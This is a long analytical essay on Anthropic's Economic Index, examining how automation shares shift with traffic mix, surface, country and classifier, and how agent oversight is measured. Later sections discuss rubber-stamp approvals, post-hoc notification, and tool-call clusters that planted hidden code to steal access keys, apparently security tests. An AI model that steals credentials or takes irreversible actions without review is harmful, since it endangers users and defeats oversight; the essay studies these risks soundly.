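This is a fairer test than comparing all of Claude.ai with all of the API. Both samples come from the same week and contain only coding, and Anthropic appears to have labelled whole Claude Code sessions instead of isolated calls. The 30-point difference is good evidence that people work differently with an agent, or at least that different people choose to use one. Startup work made up 33% of Claude Code conversations and about 13% of those on Claude.ai, and Anthropic cautioned that its data probably captured early adopters.

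Feedback loops and directive conversations were both more common on Claude Code. The increase in feedback loops is surprising because an agent that reads its own error messages should turn many of them into directive conversations. One possible reason is that the study defined a feedback loop as "task completion guided by environmental feedback", which could include errors that the agent found without the user's help. A session could then count as a feedback loop even if the user was away. Anthropic instead took the label as a sign that people were still involved, but it acknowledged that agents blur the boundary between automation and augmentation and that the framework would probably need extending.

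A more recent example shows that the product has the same effect outside coding. In the June 2026 edition, the median chat or Cowork conversation that produced a blog post or article took 13 rounds of back-and-forth, while the median Claude Code session that produced one contained a single human prompt. The classifier would probably label many of those conversations "task iteration" and many of the Claude Code sessions "directive".

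People also use each product for different work. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Study Finds Claude Research Use Centers on Data Analysis* reports that, in Anthropic's November 2026 study of research use, data analysis made up 34% of Claude sessions and 48% of Claude Code sessions. Comparing the products without accounting for the task therefore mixes the effect of the product with the effect of the work.

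### Combining the surfaces

Anthropic usually reports Claude.ai and the API separately. Combining them into one number for all of Claude requires knowing each one's share of traffic, which can't be determined from the sample sizes. In November 2025, Anthropic drew a million records from each, so merging the samples would give the API a weight of 50%, whatever its real share.

The weight makes a large difference. With automation at 45% on Claude.ai and 75% on the API, the combined share is:

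combined share = 45% × (1 − *w*) + 75% × *w*

Here *w* is the API's fraction of the records. If *w* rises from 20% to 50%, the combined share rises from 51% to 60%, even though nobody on either surface has changed how they use Claude. That nine-point increase is larger than the eight-point rise on Claude.ai that attracted attention in 2025.

The nine-point rise would be misleading in a study of behaviour, but it might matter in a study of risk, because more of Claude's traffic would be coming from software that may pass the output on without anyone reading it. Publishing the weights alongside the separate shares would let readers see whether a rise came from changed behaviour or from a change in the mix of traffic.

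### Coding's move to the API

Reporting separate shares for Claude.ai and the API also has a problem, because work can move from one to the other. Between August 2025 and February 2026, the share of tasks in computer and mathematical occupations, which are mostly coding, rose by 14% on the API and fell by 18% on Claude.ai. These appear to be relative changes, which would put coding at about 43% of Claude.ai conversations in August, compared with 35% in February.

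Anthropic links the move to the growth of Claude Code, which had come to make up a large share of the sampled API traffic. The API share therefore describes different kinds of use at the two dates. Appel and colleagues presented the August 2025 figure as evidence of how businesses embed Claude in their products. By February 2026, much of the sample came from a coding agent that a programmer may have been directing from a keyboard.

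How much the departure of coding conversations changed Claude.ai's automation share depends on which ones left. In the April 2025 study, the share of feedback loops was 18.3 percentage points higher in software conversations on Claude.ai than in other conversations, and the share of directive conversations was 11.2 points lower, so the automation share was about seven points higher. If the coding conversations that left were typical, losing them would have lowered Claude.ai's automation share from 49% to about 48.5%, only a tenth of the five-point fall between August and February.

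But the coding that left Claude.ai may not have been typical. For coding to fall from 43% to 35% of conversations, about 118 coding conversations would have had to leave out of every 1,000 conversations in August. The automation share would have dropped to 42% if all 118 were automation, and risen to 56% if all were augmentation. Anthropic describes the coding as moving from "augmentative usage" on Claude.ai to more automated workflows on the API, which suggests the move may have raised Claude.ai's automation share. In that case, the automation share fell more among the conversations that stayed than the published figures suggest. Following the same users across Claude.ai and the API would show which conversations left.

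### From single weeks to continuous sampling

For the June 2026 edition, Anthropic adopted daily sampling, which allows hourly analysis, and released the data by month. It also added a classifier for what each conversation produces, such as an explanation, a report or an app.

The main advantage is that an unusual week, such as the one with the US tax deadline, is no longer used to represent several months. The hourly data also show that people ask for recipes 2.3 times as often at 6 p.m. as on average. On Claude Code, work on the internal parts of software becomes less common at weekends, while games and automated trading become more common, so even an agent's traffic depends on when it is sampled.

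Monthly figures still vary with the calendar. In 2026, April had eight weekend days out of 30 and May had ten out of 31. If personal use makes up 35% of conversations on weekdays and 50% at weekends, and the number of conversations is the same every day, its monthly share would rise from about 39% in April to 40% in May without any change in habits. Analysts can easily correct for this small effect.

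Anthropic also changed which traffic it counts at the same time, which is a bigger problem for a long-term series. The earlier Claude.ai shares described chat, whereas the June edition combines chat and Cowork as "Claude conversations". If chat stayed at February's 44% automation, and Cowork had a 75% automation share and supplied a tenth of the combined conversations, the new share would be 47%. The change in definition would account for the whole three-point rise. Anthropic could avoid this break in the series by publishing the share for chat alone under the new method for at least one month.

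Changes to the products may soon make that harder. Anthropic brought chat and Cowork together for Pro and Max users in September 2026 and for business customers in October, according to Anthropic's *Claude Cowork and chat come together for Enterprise* (2026). A person can now ask a question and then hand over an hour of work in the same window. Anthropic may still be able to separate the two in its records, but the distinction between chat and agent surfaces will mean less to users.

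### Suspicious traffic in Utah

A sample can also contain activity that isn't ordinary use. In August 2025, Utah had the second-highest use of Claude per person in the United States, behind Washington, DC. Appel and colleagues found that a notable fraction of Utah's activity was possibly linked to coordinated abuse. Utah's directive share was also much higher than average, as one might expect if someone was using many accounts to send one-off requests.

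The researchers checked and concluded that this activity was not driving their results. A rough calculation supports their conclusion. The United States supplied 21.6% of the conversations. Utah has about 1% of the country's population but used Claude at 3.78 times the expected rate, so it supplied about 0.8% of the sample. Even if every conversation from Utah was abusive and directive, removing them would lower the global directive share only from 39% to about 38.5%.

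However, a small total effect can hide a serious local problem. The abuse may have involved thousands of conversations, and the researchers found it only because they broke the data down by state and investigated an odd result. The directive share alone could not have identified the abuse, because a popular new feature could raise the share in the same way.

The sample excluded the most obvious misuse because Appel and colleagues drew it only from conversations that Anthropic had not flagged as potential safety violations. The suspicious activity in Utah had therefore not been flagged. For the geographic analysis, they also removed conversations from hosting services, where someone might run a program that operates many accounts. Both exclusions make sense in a study of ordinary economic use, but they also mean that the published automation share would not rise if criminals began to delegate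 far more work to Claude and Anthropic flagged their conversations.

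## Can the total move when behaviour does not?

The automation share is an average over many kinds of use, so it moves when people bring Claude a different mix of tasks, even if they delegate each kind of task as often as before. This composition effect can also hide a real change in people's habits if the two push the total in opposite directions.

### Separating mix from habit

Suppose people use an AI system only for coding and personal advice, and both the mix of these uses and people's habits within each change between two samples.

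| Use | Share of use, before | Share of use, after | Automation, before | Automation, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 40% | 30% | 60% | 62% |
| Personal advice | 60% | 70% | 30% | 32% |
| **All use** | 100% | 100% | **42%** | **41%** |

People delegate more in both kinds of use, but the total falls by one percentage point because coding, where delegation is more common, has become a smaller part of the traffic.

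Demographers have the same problem when they compare death rates in a young country and an old one. A method named after the demographer Evelyn Kitagawa splits the difference into two parts:

change in total = Σ (change in weight × average rate) + Σ (change in rate × average weight)

A group's weight is its fraction of all conversations, and its rate is the automation share of those conversations. Each average is the mean of the values before and after, and Σ is the sum over the groups. In the example, the first part, the change in mix, is −0.10 × 61 + 0.10 × 31, or −3 points. The second part, the change in habits, is 2 × 0.35 + 2 × 0.65, or +2 points.

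*Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* (2026) applies the method to job postings, but uses each group's starting values instead of averages and reports the remainder as an "interaction". The two versions give different results when weights and rates change together. If automation in coding had risen from 60% to 70% and advice had stayed at 30%, the total would have stayed at 42%. With starting values, the mix accounts for −3 points, habits for +4 and the interaction for −1. With averages, the mix accounts for −3.5 and habits for +3.5. Both versions show a large increase in the share of coding that is delegated, which is not visible in the total.

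A simpler approach is to keep the weights fixed. With the original mix of 40% coding and 60% advice, the later rates in the table give a total of 44%, which correctly shows that delegation rose by two percentage points.

Agentic risk also depends on where the delegation happens. In the table, delegated coding falls from 24 to about 19 of every 100 conversations, while delegated advice rises from 18 to about 22. If the AI can change files when it codes but only produces text when it gives advice, the average conversation may have become safer even though everyone delegates more.

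### From coursework to personal use

Anthropic found that between November 2025 and February 2026, coursework fell from 19% to 12% of Claude.ai conversations and personal use rose from 35% to 42%, which leaves work at about 46% in both samples. Student holidays and an influx of casual users account for some of the change.

Holidays alone would have produced a different mix. If about eight of every 100 November conversations had disappeared because students were away, coursework would have dropped to 12%, but personal use would have risen only to 38% and work to 50%. Something else must have added personal conversations or removed work ones. Some work conversations probably disappeared because coding moved to the API.

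New users can explain part of the rise in personal use, but probably not all of it. In February, personal use made up 44% of conversations among the newest users and 38% among people who had joined a year earlier. Even replacing every year-old account with a new one would raise personal use by six points, less than the actual rise of seven.

The effect on the automation share depends on how much people delegate in each kind of use, and Anthropic gave no automation rates for work, coursework and personal use in the March 2026 edition. The possible effect is still easy to calculate. Seven points of traffic moved from coursework to personal use, so:

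composition effect = 0.07 × (automation in personal use − automation in coursework)

The automation share fell by one point between the two samples. The change in mix would explain the whole fall if personal conversations were about 14 points less automated than coursework, which is plausible. If they were 20 points less automated, the change in mix would have lowered the total by 1.4 points, so automation within each kind of use must have risen by about 0.4 points. If they were 20 points more automated, the change in mix would have raised the total by 1.4 points, partly offsetting a 2.4-point fall in automation within each kind of use.

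In the June 2026 edition, Anthropic reported that explanations and recommendations made up 47% of what Claude produced in personal conversations. Coursework ended in a document or report 21% of the time, an explanation 20% of the time, and educational materials or academic papers 17% of the time. A request for an explanation probably counts as learning, and a request for a finished essay as delegation. This suggests that coursework is more automated than personal conversations, and that the new mix pulled the February share down a little. But a student may also spend an hour revising an essay with Claude, so the kind of output is only a rough guide.

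The change in mix is therefore another reason not to read much into the one-point fall. The mix also changes within each week, as the share of personal use is roughly 15 points higher at weekends. If personal conversations were 20 points less automated than the rest, the automation share would fall by about three points every Saturday and rise again every Monday.

### Which occupations gained and lost

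The larger movements of 2025 are harder to explain by a change in mix. The next table shows the share of Claude.ai conversations in some of the main occupation groups, according to Appel and colleagues and the January 2026 edition of the Index. A dash marks a missing figure.

| Occupation group | December 2024 | August 2025 | November 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer and mathematical | – | 36% | 34% |
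| Education and library | 9% | 12% | 15% |
| Arts, design and media | – | 8% | About 11% |
| Life, physical and social science | 6% | 7% | Lower |
| Business and financial | 6% | 3% | – |
| Management | 5% | 3% | Higher |

Coding's share peaked at 40% in March 2025 and was 35% in February 2026, so it barely declined after August. Anthropic reported an 18% fall, but that would imply an August share of 43%, which is doubtful because it is above the March peak. The reported fall may come from a different way of counting.

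Between December and August, business and management together lost about five points of traffic, mostly to education and science. The automation share rose by eight points over the same period. For this change in mix alone to produce that rise, the groups that gained traffic would have to be 160 points more automated than those that lost it, which is impossible. The rise was four points when an older model labelled the August sample, but even that would require a gap of 80 points. Smaller groups may also have shifted, but with a more realistic gap of 30 points, about 13 points of traffic would have to move to produce a four-point rise.

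The shift towards education, which gained the most, would also probably have lowered the automation share rather than raised it. People who want something taught or explained are more likely to produce learning conversations, which count as augmentation. Habits may therefore have changed slightly more than the total did.

The fall between August and November fits a change in mix somewhat better. Education and the arts each gained about three points, and Anthropic linked the growth in the arts to copyediting and fiction, which people often revise over several rounds. If these two groups were 30 points less automated than the ones they displaced, the change in mix would account for nearly two points of the four-point fall. The gap would have to be almost 70 points to account for all four. For comparison, Anthropic's April 2025 figures imply that coding was about seven points more automated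 than other conversations.

Anthropic also compared the occupation groups directly, using only tasks with at least 100 conversations. It described the return to augmentation in November as "broad-based", as Appel and colleagues had described the rise in directive conversations in August. This is stronger evidence than the totals. If people had only brought a different mix of occupations' tasks, the directive share within each group, such as coding or education, would have stayed the same, so a change within most groups at once must have another cause.

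The directive share can rise in every occupational group without anyone changing their habits. Suppose that, in every group, hurried users give directive instructions in 50% of their conversations and careful users do so in 30%. If hurried users grow from 20% to 40% of each group's traffic, the directive share rises from 34% to 38% in every group. The broad pattern therefore rules out a simple change in the mix of occupations as the explanation, but new users or classifier drift could still account for it.

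How much of a change is attributed to mix also depends on the size of the groups. Between December and August, requests for new code grew and requests to fix errors declined. Both belong to the computer and mathematical group, so a decomposition by occupation counts any resulting change in the directive share as a change within the group, while a decomposition by individual task would count it as a change in mix. If requests for new code are 30 points more likely to be directive than requests to fix errors, moving 2.8 points of traffic from fixes to new code raises the directive share by about 0.8 points. Using smaller groups tends to attribute more of a change to mix, but if a person starts delegating the same task more often, no division by task could attribute that to mix.

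Outside researchers could use Anthropic's public dataset to break the total down by task. They would still have to decide how to handle the withheld figures for rare tasks, and changes of labelling model would still affect the results.

Anthropic has published a similar decomposition for the AI autonomy score, which runs from 1 to 5. In the June 2026 edition, the score averaged 0.37 points higher on Claude Code than in chat and Cowork. About two-thirds of the gap came from people leaving more decisions to Claude for the same kind of output, and the rest came from Claude Code producing a different mix of outputs. The score was higher on Claude Code for 26 of 31 kinds of output. Part of the gap could come from differences in which models people used, since Opus, the most capable class in the comparison, handled 54% of Claude Code sessions and only 10% of the others. But the gap was still 0.26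 points among conversations with Sonnet, a smaller model.

### Countries that use Claude less delegate more

Where people live can also change the total. Appel and colleagues compared countries using the August 2025 sample and found that people delegated more in countries with less use per person, even after adjusting for their tasks.

The measure of use is the Anthropic AI Usage Index, which divides a country's share of Claude conversations by its share of the world's working-age population. A country scores 1 if the two shares are equal. The United States scored 3.62, Germany 1.84, India 0.27 and Nigeria 0.2. The index tends to be about 0.7% higher in a country with 1% more income per working-age person.

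Countries use Claude for different tasks, so comparing their automation shares directly would be misleading. Coding made up over half of use in India and about a third worldwide. The researchers therefore calculated an expected automation share for each country by multiplying each task's share of the country's use by the worldwide automation rate for that task and adding the results. With the rates in the first example, a country that used Claude half for coding and half for advice would have an expected share of 0.5 × 60% + 0.5 × 30%, or 45%.

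Next, they fitted one line predicting each country's actual automation share from its expected share, and another predicting its usage index from its expected share. A country's distance from each line is its residual, the part that its tasks do not explain. Finally, they compared the two sets of residuals. This method is called partial regression. They included only countries with at least 200 conversations in the sample, because figures based on fewer would be too noisy.

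The slope was −3.112, so among countries with the same expected share, each additional point on the index was associated with an automation share about 3.1 percentage points lower. The United States is 3.35 points higher than India on the index, so the line predicts an automation share roughly ten percentage points higher in India after allowing for the tasks. R-squared was 0.394, meaning that use per person accounted for about 39% of the variation in automation that the tasks left unexplained. That is a strong relationship for a comparison of countries, but most of that variation remains unexplained.

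Appel and colleagues called the result somewhat counter-intuitive and offered only tentative explanations. Culture and economic conditions might affect how people like to work with AI. Early adopters might also prefer to hand tasks over, which would raise delegation in countries with few users because most of those users would be early adopters. The early-adopter explanation fits poorly with Anthropic's later finding that longer-standing users delegate less. In the June 2026 edition, Anthropic pointed to the International Monetary Fund's suggestion that workers in poorer countries may lack the skills and infrastructure that help AI to support their work instead of replacing it. Limits on free accounts could also contribute, since someone with only a few messages left has a reason to ask for everything at once.

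The November 2025 sample showed the same pattern across countries, and people in high-use countries also left Claude fewer decisions. But the relationship was not statistically significant across US states. Anthropic suggested that incomes and kinds of use may vary too little within the United States, and there are also fewer states than countries.

Patterns between countries don't always hold within them. In the same edition, Claude succeeded less often in countries where people wrote more educated prompts, but more often in US states where people did so. The country regression therefore doesn't show that a person who uses Claude more will start to delegate less.

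### What growth in low-use countries would do

India accounted for 7.2% of conversations in August 2025. If its use doubled while use elsewhere stayed the same, it would account for 13.4%. If India's automation share were ten points higher than elsewhere and nobody changed their habits, this growth would raise the worldwide automation share by about 0.6 points. If a larger group of low-use countries grew from 20% to 40% of conversations, with the same ten-point gap, the worldwide share would rise by two points. Readers could easily mistake such a rise for growing trust in AI, or growing carelessness, when the only change was that more people had gained access.

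Habits in those countries might change as use spreads, but the slope of −3.1 can't predict by how much. The usage index is relative, so more use in one country lowers the index everywhere else. If India's use doubled and American use stayed the same, the index for the United States would fall from 3.62 to about 3.38. Applying the slope to that fall would wrongly predict that Americans would delegate about 0.8 points more.

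The Index shows little sign of such growth in the period it covers. The gaps between countries barely changed between August and November 2025. By February 2026, the 20 countries with the highest use per person accounted for 48% of population-adjusted use, up from 45%. If anything, the country mix probably moved towards places where people delegate less. This likely had a small effect on the automation share, perhaps a few tenths of a percentage point, but the effect can't be calculated from population-adjusted figures.

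### What an adjustment for tasks leaves out

Each of these adjustments depends on matching conversations to the right O\*NET tasks, and the matches can be too broad. *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) compared survey answers from a nationally representative sample of workers with measures based on chat records. It found that the chat-based measures tended to put too many conversations into generic activities that many occupations share.

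The mismatch is large, according to some of the survey's results summarised in *Who Uses AI?* (Yin and Ogut, 2026). More than 15% of OpenAI chats were for editing written materials or documents, although only 1.6% of workers have occupations that include this task. The most common 5% of tasks made up 57% of use in chat data but 19% in the survey. Some of this gap may be real, since people also use chatbots outside their jobs, but a catch-all category is a problem for any decomposition. The shop owner's letter to her supplier and a novelist's tenth revision of a chapter could both count as editing documents. If novelists left and shop owners arrived, automation within the category would rise, and the decomposition would wrongly show a change in habits.

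Even precisely matched tasks can differ in difficulty. Anthropic notes that a debugging task in O\*NET could mean correcting a small error in one function or reorganising an entire body of code. In the country comparison, programmers in India and Germany might have the same expected automation share for debugging but bring very different problems. Some of the difference in delegation that the researchers linked to use per person could then come from differences in the work people bring.

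The match also identifies only the task, not the person doing it. A conversation about a legal contract goes under a lawyer's task whether a lawyer or a tenant wrote it, and the two may delegate very differently. Bick and colleagues found that in most occupations and tasks, fewer than half of workers use generative AI, and concluded that who adopts it may matter as much as which tasks it helps with.

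In Anthropic's survey of Claude users, women made up 12% of the respondents whose usage Anthropic could examine, and their automation share was 7.3 points lower than men's after adjusting for occupation. If women grew from 12% to 30% of users and everyone kept their habits, the total automation share would fall by about 1.3 points, and adjusting for occupation would not remove the fall. The respondents were not a representative sample, so the true gap may be different.

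Yin and Ogut tested how well an adjustment for occupation works with the Index. Computer and mathematical occupations generate about 32% of conversations on Claude.ai but make up 3.4% of US employment, while food preparation generates 0.7% of conversations and makes up 8.8% of employment. The researchers measured occupations' exposure to AI separately with each of the five samples and estimated how that exposure related to employment. The five estimates differed, but reweighting the occupations to match the US workforce shrank the spread between them by 51%. The spread shrank by 32% for wages and by only 15% for labour force participation.

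These results are about exposure to AI, so the percentages don't apply to the automation share. But they show that the changing mix of occupations can be an important reason why two samples of the Index lead to different conclusions, and that correcting for it can still leave half or more of the difference. Yin and Ogut attribute the rest to changes in the tasks people bring within each occupation and to differences in classification.

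## Is a directive conversation an AI acting unattended?

A directive conversation is usually not an AI acting unattended, at least in a chat window. The directive label means that someone gave Claude a complete task and said little more. Agentic risk depends on whether Claude also changed something outside the conversation before anyone reviewed the result, which the classifier's instructions don't cover. Claude does this in some directive conversations but not in many others, and it also does so in some conversations classified as augmentation.

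### Four things the label runs together

The directive label describes how much a person interacts with the AI. Treating it as a sign of unattended action also requires assumptions about how much the AI decides, whether its work changes anything outside the conversation, and whether somebody reviews that work before it takes effect. The six invented examples in the table show how freely these three things can vary.

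| Example | Likely label | How much the AI decides | Changes something outside? | Reviewed first? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A student types "translate this paragraph" and reads the answer | Directive | Little | No | Yes |
| The shop owner asks for a complete website and looks through it before putting it online | Directive | A lot | Not until she publishes it | Yes |
| A retailer's software asks Claude whether a refund claim meets the rules, and pays if the answer is yes | Directive | Little | Yes, through the software | No |
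| A programmer asks an agent to repair a fault, and a colleague must approve the repair before release | Directive | A lot | Not until the colleague approves | Yes |
| An office manager tells an agent to clear old files from a shared drive, and it deletes them while she is at lunch | Directive | A lot | Yes | No |
| An engineer sends an agent 15 messages in an afternoon about a customer database, and it changes the live data after each one | Task iteration | A moderate amount | Yes | No |

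Five of the six are directive, but only the refund and the deleted files are unattended consequential actions. The refund is easy to overlook because Claude only answers a question about the retailer's rules, and the retailer's software moves the money. A transcript of the exchange would look as harmless as the translation's.

The engineer's session has the opposite problem. She interacts with the agent all afternoon, so the classifier would probably label the session task iteration, which counts as augmentation. But she sees each change only after the agent has made it, and a customer could receive a wrong bill before her next message.

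A rise in the automation share means more unattended consequential actions only if such actions are more common in automated conversations than in augmented ones. Suppose one occurs in 1% of automated conversations but in 2% of augmented ones, because long agent sessions involve a lot of follow-up. At an automation share of 45%, 15.5 of every 1,000 conversations would contain such an action. At 55%, the number would fall to 14.5. If the two rates were swapped, the number would rise from 14.5 to 15.5. The Index reports neither rate, so even the direction of the effect is uncertain.

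### How much the AI decides

Anthropic introduced the AI autonomy score to measure how much decision-making users hand to Claude, which the automation share leaves out. The January 2026 edition of the Index gives the example of a request to translate a paragraph into French, which is highly automated but leaves Claude little to decide. A classifier rates each conversation from 1 ("none") to 5 ("extreme"). It writes out its reasoning before giving a rating, because Anthropic found that this substantially improved the ratings. Appel and colleagues reported an average of 3.4 for Claude.ai in that edition.

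The score varies sensibly with what people ask for. In the June 2026 edition, Anthropic found the lowest scores for calculations, translations and answers to questions, and high scores for apps, websites, games and presentations, which involve many possible choices. The kinds of output with higher scores also tended to take more computation.

But the score does not measure the stakes. Designing a game can involve hundreds of choices and harm nobody, while a calculation that leaves almost nothing to decide can still put the wrong dose on a prescription. In November 2025, software development and personal life management both averaged about 3.5, so the score can't be used to tell which is more likely to affect a working computer system.

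A single score also combines different kinds of decision. In its June 2026 study of Claude Code, Anthropic had a model list the meaningful decisions in each session and attribute each one to Claude or the user. Planning decisions covered what to do, which approach to take and what counted as finished. Execution decisions covered which files to change, what code to write and which commands to run. On average, people made about 70% of the planning decisions and 20% of the execution decisions.

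Execution can matter as much as planning for agentic risk. The office manager made the main planning decision when she asked the agent to clear out old files. But she left the agent to decide which files counted as old, and a mistake there could destroy the company's accounts.

In the same study, Claude took about eight actions per prompt when users made more than 80% of the execution decisions, and about 16 when Claude made more than 80% of the planning decisions. Claude therefore did more between prompts when it did most of the planning, but users who kept close control of the details still let it take several actions at a time.

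### Where the score and the automation share disagree

The clearest mismatch between the directive label and Claude's autonomy appears when API and chat use are compared. In November 2025, 64% of API records were directive, compared with 32% of Claude.ai conversations. But Anthropic found that Claude.ai users gave Claude more autonomy on average, and that API users gave it less at every level of task complexity.

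The kinds of work on the API help explain this. That week's requests included sorting emails into predefined categories and building invoice systems. Sorting an email is directive because it is a complete task, but a developer has already chosen the categories and Claude only has to pick one. The format of the API records may also account for part of the gap, since a single reply has room for fewer decisions than a whole conversation.

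API use can be risky even when the AI has little autonomy. Claude had almost no freedom in the refund example, but its answer still moved money. A developer may leave the AI few decisions precisely because software will act on its answer without anyone checking it.

The two measures also diverged over time. According to the marketing news site PPC Land, augmentation on Claude.ai rose from 52% to 53% of conversations between November 2025 and February 2026, while the average autonomy score rose from 3.38 to 3.41, meaning people left Claude slightly more decisions. If the automation share were a good substitute for autonomy, the score should have fallen.

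The increase in autonomy is too small to support much more than that. A rise of 0.03 points is equivalent to three in every 100 conversations moving up one step on the scale. Anthropic reported that the change was statistically significant, but with a million conversations almost any change would be, and significance does not rule out classifier drift. A shift towards harder tasks is an unlikely explanation, because February's prompts were slightly simpler than November's and people on Claude.ai tend to give Claude a little more autonomy on complex work.

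The measures sometimes agree. Countries that use Claude more per person have both lower automation and lower autonomy. Claude Code and chat also differ in the same direction on both measures, and by much more than chat changed over the winter. Anthropic found a 0.37-point gap in autonomy between Claude Code and chat (including Cowork), about 12 times the winter change. Roughly 0.25 points of that gap came from people delegating more when asking for the same kind of output. For scripts and snippets of code, the gap was 0.53 points.

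A blog post typically took 13 rounds in chat or Cowork but a single prompt in Claude Code, so Claude Code users interacted less and probably left Claude more of the decisions about what to write. They may still have read every word before publishing. An article saved on someone's computer doesn't affect anyone else until that person shares it.

### What agents do in practice

Anthropic's February 2026 study, *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*, looks more directly at actions and oversight. It uses data from Claude Code and the public API, collected in late 2025 and early 2026. For Claude Code, the researchers could follow a session from start to finish and see how long Claude worked, what it asked and when the user stepped in. For the API, they took a random sample of 998,481 tool calls from thousands of customers and had Claude assess each one in its context. They could not link these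 calls into sessions, so the API data covers many products in less detail.

| Measure | Data | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Median time Claude works before stopping | Claude Code | About 45 seconds |
| Time exceeded by one turn in 1,000 | Claude Code | Rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026 |
| Sessions in which Claude needs no approval for any action | Claude Code | About 20% for newer users, over 40% for users with 750 sessions |
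| Turns that the user interrupts | Claude Code | 5% for new users, about 9% for experienced ones |
| Tool calls with at least one apparent safeguard | API | 80% |
| Tool calls with some apparent human involvement | API | 73% |
| Tool calls that appear irreversible | API | 0.8% |

#### Turn length

The growth in the longest turns attracted the most attention, but the median turn stayed between 40 and 55 seconds for months. The longest turns got somewhat shorter after mid-January, as the number of Claude Code users doubled in about a month and people returned from holiday to more tightly defined work.

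The time increased smoothly across model releases. If better models had caused all of the increase, the time should have jumped with each release. Anthropic suggests that experienced users also came to trust the product more and gave it more ambitious tasks, and that the product improved.

Turn length is a poor measure of unattended action, because a programmer might watch the screen throughout a 45-minute turn or leave the room during a 45-second one. It is also unrelated to the damage Claude could do, since deleting a folder takes less than a second.

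#### Approvals and interruptions

At the time of the study, Claude Code's default settings required users to approve each action. Experienced users were about twice as likely as newer ones to turn approval off for a whole session, but they also interrupted Claude more often. Anthropic concluded that experienced users were still supervising Claude, but by stepping in when something went wrong instead of approving each action.

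That is a plausible reading, but a user who has to approve a command can stop it before it runs, while a user who interrupts can only stop later commands. In software development the difference is often small, because programmers can usually test code and restore an earlier version before release. It would matter much more if the agent were emailing customers.

Interruptions are also fairly rare. A typical Claude Code session has about four turns, so if experienced users interrupted 9% of turns at random, about 31% of their sessions would contain an interruption. Users also interrupt for reasons other than correcting Claude. About a third of interruptions supplied missing technical context or corrected Claude, 17% happened because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much, and another 7% happened because the user had received enough help.

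Between August and December 2025, Anthropic's staff went from intervening an average of 5.4 times per Claude Code session to 3.3 times, while Claude's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. Whether people are right to check less is a separate question.

Claude also stops on its own. It asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and on complex tasks it asked more often than users interrupted it. It most often stopped to offer a choice between approaches (35% of stops). Only 11% of stops were to get approval or confirmation before acting.

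Each of these questions prompts a reply from the user, and enough replies could change a session's label from directive to task iteration. A reply about the colour of a button counts as interaction just as much as permission to delete a database. An agent that asks many trivial questions could therefore lower the automation share without giving anyone more control over its consequential actions.

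#### Safeguards and irreversible actions

The API results are the most relevant to unattended consequential action. People appear to be involved in most tool calls, and only 0.8% of the calls in the sample are irreversible, though that is still about 8,000 actions. If irreversible actions occurred at random at that rate, an agent that took 40 actions per session would take at least one irreversible action in more than a quarter of its sessions. The real proportion is likely to be lower, because irreversible actions probably cluster in particular kinds of work, such as writing to customers.

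Anthropic's post gives separate rates for irreversible actions and unsupervised actions, but not the percentage of actions that are both, which would be the most useful number. If irreversibility and lack of supervision were unrelated, about 0.2% of tool calls would be both, or some 2,200 in the sample. The overlap could be zero if people supervised every irreversible action, or 0.8% if they supervised none.

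Human involvement was also less common on harder work, apparent in 87% of tool calls for the simplest goals, such as editing a line of code, but only 67% for complex ones, such as writing a compiler. Approving each step becomes less practical as the number of steps grows. A given fall in supervision is more worrying on complex tasks than on simple ones, because long tasks give an agent more chances to go wrong.

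All these figures rely on Claude's reading of the context around a tool call. When the researchers checked by hand, Claude was nearly always right when it reported no human involvement, but it sometimes reported involvement where there was none. For example, an automated moderation system handles messages from users who are not supervising it. Anthropic therefore treats its estimates of human involvement as upper bounds. The estimates could also be too low, because a customer's staff may review Claude's work later in a system Anthropic cannot see.

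Some of the actions may not have been real. One group of tool calls executed cryptocurrency trades and averaged 7.7 out of 10 for autonomy, but Anthropic could not tell whether real money moved. The group with the highest average risk, at 6.0, planted hidden code to steal the keys that give access to software. Anthropic expects many of the riskiest groups were security tests.

The sample counts tool calls, so agents that take many small steps affect the results more than agents that finish in one or two. Nearly half of the calls were for software engineering, where mistakes are comparatively easy to find and reverse. Anthropic expects riskier uses to become more common as agents spread to other fields. The 0.8% figure from early 2026 is therefore weak evidence about agents in hospitals or banks later in the year.

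### When does a check count as review?

A person can be "in the loop" without being able to prevent anything the agent does. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026), a review of how developers build agents, describes three common arrangements. An agent can pause for approval before each potentially consequential action, act and then present the results for inspection, or work alone until something such as sensitive data or an irreversible step triggers a request for help. A classifier might reasonably label any of these as involving a human.

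Only approval in advance reliably gives someone a chance to stop an action. Inspection afterwards works just as well if the agent has only prepared a draft, as when the programmer's colleague reviews the repair before release, but it comes too late to save the deleted files. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) likewise argues that an agent that asks only after an irreversible action is just notifying the person, who has no control over it. Triggers work only if they catch the right actions.

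Even when people approve an agent's actions in advance, they may not check them. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) argues that when people approve actions as a matter of routine, an agent has more autonomy in practice than its settings suggest. Someone who clicks "yes" 40 times without reading has approved 40 actions but checked none of them. The pressure to approve without reading is strong where agents produce more than people can read, as Wilmers and colleagues found at Anthropic.

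Software now does some of this checking. In August 2026, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced that auto mode had become the default on most of its individual and team plans. In this mode, an automated check reviews each action, allows safe ones and blocks risky ones while Claude looks for another way to do the job. In October, Anthropic said it would extend the default to new sessions in most Claude apps on its Pro, Max and Team plans. The February figures for approvals therefore predate the change in default settings.

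A consequential action counts as unattended if no person has reviewed it, so auto mode makes more of Claude's actions unattended. But Anthropic reports that auto mode caught more dangerous commands than manual review in its tests, so the number of unattended actions could rise while the harm from them falls. The automation share might not change, because a programmer who no longer approves each command can still type as many messages as before.

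Other companies' products vary just as much. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), a survey of 30 agents, rates their autonomy from level 1, where the user directs the work and makes the decisions, to level 5, where the user only observes. It places chat assistants such as Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini at levels 1 to 3, because they carry out one set of actions and then wait for the next message. Five of the 30 agents have a mode that lets users watch critical actions as they happen.

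Anthropic's labels are harder to apply to agents on business platforms. People choose the triggers, permitted actions and safeguards when they design the agent. If it is triggered when an invoice arrives, it may start work without anyone typing a request. All the human involvement may have happened weeks earlier, and a classifier that reads one exchange between the software and the model would have little evidence of how careful those people were.

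### Does API output go straight into other systems?

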